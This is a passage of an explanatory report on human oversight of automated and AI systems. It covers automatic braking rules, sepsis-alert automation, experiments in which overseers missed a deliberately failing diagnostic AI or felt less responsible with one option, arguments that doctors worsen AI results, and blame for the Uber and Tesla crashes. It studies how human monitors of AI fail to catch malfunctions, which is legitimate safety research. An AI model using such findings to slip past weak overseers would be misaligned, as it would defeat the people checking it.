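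False braking is more dangerous on a bus than in a car, because some passengers are standing and none wear seat belts. Transport for London (TfL) has required automatic braking on new buses since 2024. TfL's *bus safety standard bus braking data analysis* describes a model that compared the pedestrians automatic braking would save with the passengers it would injure. In the model, automatic braking could be beneficial overall if false braking was rare enough, but the model relied on limited data about how often buses brake in ordinary service.

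In the United States, most carmakers began fitting automatic brakes under a voluntary agreement. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule requiring them on nearly all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph without the driver's help, and must detect pedestrians in the dark. In two other tests, it must drive over a steel plate and pass between two parked cars without braking falsely. The main industry group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, arguing that the technology could not practicably meet the requirements.

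The rule covers the vehicles a manufacturer sells, but automatic braking cannot prevent a collision if someone turns it off, as Uber did with the factory-fitted system in its self-driving test car.

### Would a medical treatment meet the same conditions?

People came to accept automatic action in these vehicles under fairly specific conditions: there was very little time to act, the action was narrow, false alarms were few, and a mistake usually did little harm. Automatically giving an antibiotic for suspected sepsis would meet some of these conditions better than others.

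The comparison with medical cases is weakest on time. The Tupolev's captain had 36 seconds after the resolution advisory, and a driver may have one second, which is too little time to get a second opinion. The woman on the surgical ward waited seventy-five minutes, which was long enough to call another doctor if the hospital had one. If no doctor could come for three hours, her position would be more like the pilot's. Prescription renewals are not like the pilot's case at all in this respect while one of Doctronic's reviewers is available.

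Auto GCAS can also wait until the last safe moment to act, because a jet is unharmed until it hits the ground. Sepsis does its damage gradually, so any delay can add to the harm. A hospital could let the software act only after an alert had gone unanswered for, say, thirty minutes, but this would not reduce false alarms as it does in the F-16. A pilot's failure to pull up is strong evidence that something is wrong with the pilot, which is the danger the system is there for. An unopened alert mostly shows that the doctor is busy, so the patient is no more likely to have sepsis after the thirty minutes than before.

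Narrow actions are easier to automate. Auto GCAS can pull a jet up, but it can't choose a new target or fly the jet home. Giving a single first dose of one antibiotic and renewing a prescription unchanged are similarly narrow. Treating septic shock is broader, because someone has to choose drugs, fluids and vasopressors and keep adjusting them as the patient responds. Even the single antibiotic dose is less self-contained than automatic braking, because the right drug depends on where the infection is and how well the patient's kidneys work, and the program has to find both in the record.

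Sepsis software has a high rate of false alarms. The TREWS figures work out at roughly one for every twenty patient encounters, and drivers would not accept a car that braked hard for no reason once in every twenty trips. Some of those false alarms may still justify a doctor's visit, but they don't justify giving the patient a drug.

Whether that rules out automatic treatment depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A false alarm from Auto GCAS spoils a manoeuvre, and one from TPWS usually makes a train late. A needless first dose of antibiotic is usually harmless too, but it can cause a serious allergic reaction, which is far worse than a late train. In this respect, ordering blood tests automatically is much more like braking a train than giving the drug automatically is.

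Transport also has the advantage that people notice the system's mistakes. A driver whose car brakes on an empty road knows at once that it was wrong, and enough complaints from drivers can start a federal investigation. A patient who receives an antibiotic without having an infection will usually get better and go home, and the staff may well conclude that the drug worked. A hospital would have to review its records to find out how often its software led to needless treatment.

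## Experiments on people who oversee AI: do they catch its errors and feel responsible?

Hospitals keep doctors in charge of diagnostic software partly so that someone will catch its mistakes. A doctor in this role is an *overseer*, a person assigned to watch an AI system and intervene when it errs. Researchers test overseers by planting errors in a system's output and counting how many the overseers miss.

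### Heart sounds and an AI system that broke down

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to listen to recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. Eleven were experienced physicians, 19 were residents working under supervision, and 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them all that the AI system helping them was 96% accurate.

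The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations by hand. Each participant classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, and the recommendations got worse with each block. In the last block they were all wrong. The sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

| Block | AI system correct | Participants correct after seeing its advice |
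|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than people without it |
| 3 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than people without it |
| 4 | 0% | 58% |

Random guessing would have been 50% accurate in the last block. Half the participants had to answer before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. Some people must have switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

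Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, the number rose to 18 (37.5%).

Having people make their own judgment before they see an AI's advice is a popular safeguard, but the evidence for it is mixed. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people resist bad advice. In the last block, however, participants who judged first got 52% right, while those who saw the advice first got 65%. Individual scores varied so widely that this gap alone could be chance, so it's safer to conclude that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion first.

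A calculation suggests why the failure was hard to spot. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time unaided, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with a system that is 90% accurate on about 2.6 of every ten recordings. If its accuracy falls to 60%, she will disagree on about 4.4. That difference is hard to notice over ten recordings, and any of the disagreements could be her own mistake. The participants seem to have doubted their own judgment. Those who judged first lost confidence in their unaided answers, although the answers were no worse, and they did so before they lost trust in the AI.

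This explanation is weaker for the last block, where the same doctor would disagree on eight out of ten recordings, yet only a third of those who judged first reported a decline when asked.

The experiment has clear limits. It took place in a laboratory, without patients or other clinical information. The system always declined quickly and in the same order. The mismatched pictures appeared at the same time as the total failure, so nobody can tell which affected people more. Real malfunctions may be subtler, and busy doctors may do worse.

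Experience seems to help people catch an AI's errors, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. In one version, the physicians failed to realise that the treatment didn't work at all.

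### Drone overseers with one option or several

A designer could respond by giving overseers less room for error. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying itself. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled an emergency, such as a failing battery or strong wind. When the video ended, six possible actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one.

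A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. One group could still choose from all six actions, and the other groups from four, two or one. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, explains that each of the first nine emergencies had exactly one solution, which the system never greyed out.

People with one option made the best decisions and made them fastest, which was almost inevitable because they only had to approve the right answer. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups with two, four and six options.

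In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". Those with one option felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. All the groups held the developer about equally responsible, so the one-option group did not shift blame to the developer.

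A company may employ an overseer both to prevent crashes and to have someone accountable for those that still happen. In this experiment, leaving people only one option was the only restriction that clearly improved their decisions, but it also made them feel less responsible. Leaving two options didn't reduce their sense of responsibility, but it brought no detectable gain in accuracy. The company could still name an overseer who had only one option in an accident report, but that person would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

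Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer overseers "pseudo-choices" to make them feel responsible. The last trial in their experiment suggests that this could work. No participant could have saved the drone, but those with several useless options felt more responsible than those with one. An overseer's sense of responsibility is therefore a poor guide to their actual responsibility.

Overseers may also lose interest in a job that consists of approving things. The one-option group found the task less meaningful than the groups with two or six options, and the gap widened over the ten trials. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, with no real drone at stake, and professional pilots might react differently. The improvement in decisions also depended on the AI system being right in all of the first nine emergencies. The same design would force people to crash whenever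 the system greyed out the only safe action.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk. The table applies them to the two experiments.

| Condition | Heart sounds | Drone with one option |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it | Yes. The participant gave the final answer. | Hardly any. Rejecting the only option meant a crash. |
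| Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to see the risk and how to reduce it | Partial. People could judge a single sound fairly well, but few knew that the system was failing. | Partial. People saw the video and sensor readings, but had only seconds to use them. |
| Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out | Apparently yes. People could replay each sound as often as they liked. | Apparently yes, for ten short videos. A long, dull shift would be harder. |
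| Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk | Nothing suggests otherwise. | Yes, judging by people's written reasons for their choices. |

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. On their account, an effective overseer meets these conditions and also has the right intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The first three conditions are close to Matthias's requirements of knowledge and control.

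On this account, it would be unfair to hold the drone overseer who had only one option responsible for a crash that the AI system's restriction made unavoidable. The heart-sound participants are a harder case because they could hear each recording themselves, so they bear some responsibility for a wrong answer. It is much less reasonable to blame them for not noticing that the whole system had broken down, since a single doctor sees few cases and often can't tell whether they or the system is wrong.

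Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share accountability, because they can use monitoring tools that would reveal a malfunction sooner than a doctor treating patients under time pressure would notice it. A hospital can, for example, compare thousands of recommendations with what the patients turned out to have.

Making individual overseers more accountable can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues note that people who have to file a report whenever they override the system may accept a wrong output because they can't think of a good explanation for rejecting it. A hospital that wants doctors to object to bad advice should therefore ask for their reasons when they accept advice as well as when they reject it, at least in a sample of cases.

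These conditions help explain why an overseer failed, but they aren't enough to decide whether a hospital should have one. A doctor may have the power to overrule an AI system, good intentions and a fair understanding of the case, and still be wrong more often than the system.

### The argument that doctors make good AI worse

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that language models already rival or outperform doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They add that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also beats the two together, so a doctor who checks the system's work will tend to make the result worse.

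*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) gives two reasons why doctors who oversee AI could make its results worse. People often override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do so most. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose some of their own skill, which makes their corrections worse. The article predicts that autonomous AI could be ready for some medical workflows, "maybe many", by 2030.

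The authors would benefit financially if regulators stopped requiring doctors to review AI decisions. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI primary-care company that Neal Khosla runs. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* points out that Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests are a good reason to check the authors' evidence, but they don't refute the argument.

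Much of that evidence compares AI alone with doctors alone. In one study, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis in difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI system to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial is striking evidence of delay under standard care, but it didn't test whether the AI system would have done worse with a doctor checking each change of dose.

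### How accurate a correction has to be

Some arithmetic shows what Emanuel and colleagues' argument requires. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI system is right, *f* the share of its errors that a reviewer fixes, and *b* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review improves accuracy when

(1 − *a*) × *f* > *a* × *b*

If the system is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who fixes half of its errors adds five percentage points of accuracy, but she loses that gain if she also spoils one in 18 of its correct answers. If the system is right 99% of the time, spoiling one in 198 is enough to cancel the gain from fixing half of the errors. Reviewers therefore have to become much more selective as the system improves, though a reviewer who changes only obvious mistakes could keep *b*, the share of correct answers she spoils, very low. The formula also counts all errors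 equally, but a doctor who spoils ten trivial recommendations and stops one fatal overdose has helped her patients overall.

In the heart-sound experiment, participants scored nearly nine points below the AI when it was working and 58 points above it when it had failed completely. If a system were always in one of these two states, human review would increase the number of correct answers only if the system was broken more than about 13% of the time. A hospital should notice a fault that common and switch the system off. This is a rough calculation from one small experiment, but it suggests that a doctor's review lowers accuracy while the AI is working, in exchange for protection against a breakdown that somebody else could detect.

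### What the pooled experiments found

Emanuel and colleagues rely partly on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It is now mainly of historical interest because most of the systems in it were not generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

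The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than the humans, adding a human reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When the humans were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations.

Using the same experimental design for two tasks, one team of researchers found that people using AI did worse than the AI alone on one task, but better than either people or the AI alone on the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

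Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the small part of the data that included results for AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues made only small checks of the agents' work. Still, finding the same pattern in two almost separate sets of studies is good support for Emanuel and colleagues' general claim.

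The comparison is a little unfair to the combination, however, because researchers can see afterwards whether the human or the AI did better, while a hospital has to choose beforehand. Results also varied widely between experiments. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which could mean that checking a finished answer is a poor use of a doctor's time. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this finding is exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

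### Recent trials with doctors

*AI Consilium (2026)* summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, from 2025, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than doctors without it, but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Neither of the later two trials clearly showed doctors with AI beating AI alone, but this does not show that the doctors made the AI's results worse, as Emanuel and colleagues predict they would.

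The results of a larger study are closer to their prediction. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The current version of the paper includes a randomised study in which 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases. They could use no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and whatever they liked for the other two. The doctors wrote better plans with AI access, but still scored below many AI systems working alone.

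The doctors mostly failed to use good suggestions. When they consulted GPT-5.4, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average, and they often left out appropriate steps it had proposed. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all its suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced a better result than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so the doctors knew some things the model had missed.

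This calculation is the best reason to think that a doctor might improve on a stronger AI system's plans. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, which a doctor can fix by adding a step, without overruling anything. But the combined plans were only calculated, not produced by doctors working with the AI, and a real doctor would still have to recognise the occasional harmful suggestion.

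Clinicians have improved on AI systems in some experiments, mostly where the system was weak. In the heart-sound experiment, participants outperformed the failing system in the last three blocks. In the AMIE simulation, doctors' edits improved the follow-up plans but not the diagnoses. A hospital could therefore accept the system's diagnosis unless the doctor has a specific objection, and ask the doctor to concentrate on the follow-up plan.

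Most of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) makes the same point about studies comparing doctors with AI, and concludes that these studies do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" because healthcare is about people. That may justify having a doctor talk to the patient, but it doesn't show that the doctor's corrections are accurate.

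### Trust and skill after years of use

Laboratory experiments last about an hour, but a hospital may use the same AI system for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all of them.

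The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned how good the system was, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled over the same period, which would make careful checking harder. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but many errors harm patients without killing them.

Long use of AI may also weaken the skills needed to oversee it. *AI in medicine (2026)*, a review of research on this risk, warns that doctors may perform worse when they lose access to the AI, and that trainees get less practice when they handle fewer cases themselves. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. The heart-sound experiment was too short to detect such a loss.

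Emanuel and colleagues treat loss of skill as a reason to remove doctors from the loop, but it also makes removing them more dangerous. If the program fails, the hospital will need doctors who can still recognise a heart murmur by ear. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that having doctors judge cases first may preserve their skills, even though it takes longer and did not improve accuracy in their experiment. A hospital could ask for this in a sample of cases to keep doctors in practice.

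## The Uber and Tesla crashes: how blame was divided between driver and company

In the heart-sound experiment, the software gave advice and a person gave the final answer. A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without its supervisor's approval, which puts it at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. If a doctor misses a sepsis alert, the patient goes untreated, but if a safety driver stops watching, the car keeps driving with no one to correct its mistakes.

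In both jobs, though, a named person is formally in charge. After an accident, prosecutors and juries have to decide how much that formal role should matter. They reached very different results in two American crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Tesla driven by its owner.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving software was following a test route through Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel as safety driver. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

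The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that the software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and predicted its path partly from its earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

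| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path. |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner detects an "other" object, which the software expects to stay still. |
| 4.2 | The software classifies her as a vehicle again, and soon predicts that she will travel along the lane to the left. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and "other". |
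| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, first standing still and then travelling along the left lane. |
| 1.5 | She becomes "other" again, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | She becomes a bicycle directly in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her. The software recognises an emergency and holds back its emergency braking for one second. |
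| 0.2 | The second ends. An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer. |

Uber had built in the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software paused to check whether the hazard was real or to let the driver take over. The car made no sound to alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. If it could only soften the impact, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

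The NTSB's speeds suggest that the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency, and that it covered about 19 of those metres during the one-second pause. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, so immediate full braking might still not have prevented the collision, but the car would have hit her far more slowly. Uber had capped the software's braking at 0.71 g, so the software could not have stopped the car in time even without the pause. The F-16's ground-collision system also waits, but it acts while it can still save the jet.

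The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which together roughly halve rear-end crashes. Uber set both to switch off whenever its own software was driving. It did this because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing competing commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying how Herzberg walked across 20 runs. The car missed her in 17 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

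### The driver's phone and Uber's supervision

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On her first pass along the same road that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

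She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, and that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If so, she was distracted by something her employer had supplied. She pleaded guilty, so no trial settled what she had been looking at.

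Uber had originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record events. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber nevertheless knew that some drivers broke its ban on phones, because it had identified 18 who did so between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had recently given her an award for her overall performance.

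The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture". The company's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's light oversight of self-driving tests.

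The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The case went to another county to avoid a conflict of interest, because the county attorney's office in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber (Jones Day, 2019). Polk (2019), the county attorney who took the case, wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. The NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety culture eight months later.

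Polk sent the case back for a decision about the driver. She thought the video of the collision probably did not show the scene accurately, and asked for an expert to work out what the driver should have seen and when.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which ABC15 says carries a prison sentence of at least a year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

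Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona. However, only the safety driver was convicted of a crime.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) borrows the term and argues that when an operator takes the blame, this protects the automated system instead and harms the operator. Elish's main examples are a nuclear accident and an air crash.

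In 1979, a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room did not show the reactor's water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe that helped set off the accident, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

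In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Its nose then rose so high that the computer rejected the readings and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

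Elish argues that the certification rules add to the problem. Under those rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, no component has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its software indicated that it had delivered no dose when it had, and the technicians could only have known otherwise if patients complained of pain. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the accidents. Elish suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed immediately after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the whole system.

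The response to the Tempe crash followed this pattern at first. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Elish's examples can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly, since she chose them to illustrate the idea. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made serious mistakes, but objects to treating them as the whole explanation.

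### What Vasquez could have prevented and what only Uber could change

Vasquez could have prevented Herzberg's death. She had working brakes and a clear line of sight, and she would have had enough time if she had been watching the road. The Air France pilots were misled by alarms while trying to save their aircraft, but Vasquez missed the danger because she wasn't looking. She therefore had much more control than the typical operator in a moral crumple zone.

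Only Uber, not the driver, could change how the software tracked people, when it braked, whether the Volvo's own system was on, and how many people were in the car. Uber changed all of these before it resumed testing nine months later. The new software allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, kept track of where an object had been, and braked hard even if it could only soften an impact. Uber also solved the radar conflict with Volvo's help, put a second person back in each car, and installed cameras that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

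A more careful driver than Vasquez would have saved Herzberg, but the tests would still have been unsafe. People are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail, and Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe alone. Sooner or later one of them would have been looking away when the software made a serious mistake. Vasquez's lawyer made the same argument at her sentencing, saying that a crash was inevitable.

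The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. This is a good reply, because Vasquez had accepted the job and completed at least three weeks of training, and Uber could dismiss drivers for using a phone. Playing a television show at the wheel was also a choice, unlike a lapse of attention that happens however hard a person tries. A driver who agrees to watch the road and then neglects to do so deserves blame whatever her employer did, because other people are relying on her.

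But Vasquez's blame does not reduce Uber's. If a night guard falls asleep, the guard is at fault, and so is an employer who has already caught 18 guards asleep and still rarely checks. Elish's idea describes the criminal outcome in Tempe better than it describes Vasquez's behaviour, because she received all of the criminal punishment but deserved only some of the blame. Since Polk gave no reasons, it is hard to say whether Arizona law gave prosecutors a realistic way to charge the company.

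### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It passed a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

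As in Tempe, the software had detected important parts of the scene. It had registered the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, which argued that McGee alone was to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla had successfully blamed the driver, who had been drinking, in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. This time the victims were bystanders, who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. The judge ruled before the trial that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

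According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技, 2026), the jury held Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025, leaving 67% for McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

### How comparative fault works

The jury could hold both of them responsible because of a rule called *comparative fault*. The jury decides whose conduct or product contributed to the harm, assigns each contributor a percentage of the responsibility, and sets the sum that would compensate the victims. In states where each party pays only its own share, a party that is 33% responsible owes 33% of that sum. Tesla's share was $43 million, which implies that the jury put the total losses at about $130 million.

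Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so the jury does not divide them by percentage of fault. This is why Tesla owed $243 million even though the jury thought McGee was twice as responsible.

The rule suits crashes like this one because they usually result from more than one failure. McGee would not have hit anyone if he had watched the road, and he might not have if the car had stopped for the sign it had detected. No experiment can show which failure was the "real" cause, but a jury can judge how far each party fell short of what it should have done. Another jury might have chosen a figure other than 33%.

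A criminal court can't divide guilt this way. It either convicts a defendant or doesn't, and another person's carelessness is not usually a defence. No civil jury divided the blame for the Tempe crash, because Uber settled. A jury might have assigned shares of the blame to Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg, who was breaking Arizona's traffic law by crossing where she did. Uber would probably have had to pay Vasquez's share as well, since employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. Tesla did not have to pay McGee's share because he was a customer, not an employee.

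The Uber decision was a prosecutor's, about a crime, while the Tesla decision was a civil verdict about a product, in a different state. These differences make it risky to conclude from the two cases that the law has become tougher on companies.

### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the Tesla verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had argued that the verdict was contrary to basic Florida law and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

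In July 2026, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't follow from the division of blame alone, because a company can be less responsible than the driver and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which, if true, would be a much better reason to reverse the award.

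The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would create a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that limit applied to Tesla's $43 million in compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

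The Chamber's page on the case lists the appeal as pending. If the court reduces or removes only the punitive damages, the jury's finding that Tesla was one-third responsible will stand.

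## Mock jury studies: when doctors are blamed for following or rejecting AI

The Tesla jury blamed a driver who had stopped watching the road. A doctor who overrules an AI system is in a different position, because her job includes disagreeing with it when she thinks it is wrong. But if she is mistaken and the patient sues, the hospital's records will show that the software was right.

Courts have decided too few cases to show how juries treat doctors who follow or reject AI advice. Sokol reported in September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor (cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*). Researchers have therefore relied on *vignettes*, short written cases that people read before judging the doctor. Most participants are members of the public acting as jurors, and each decides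 alone.

### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

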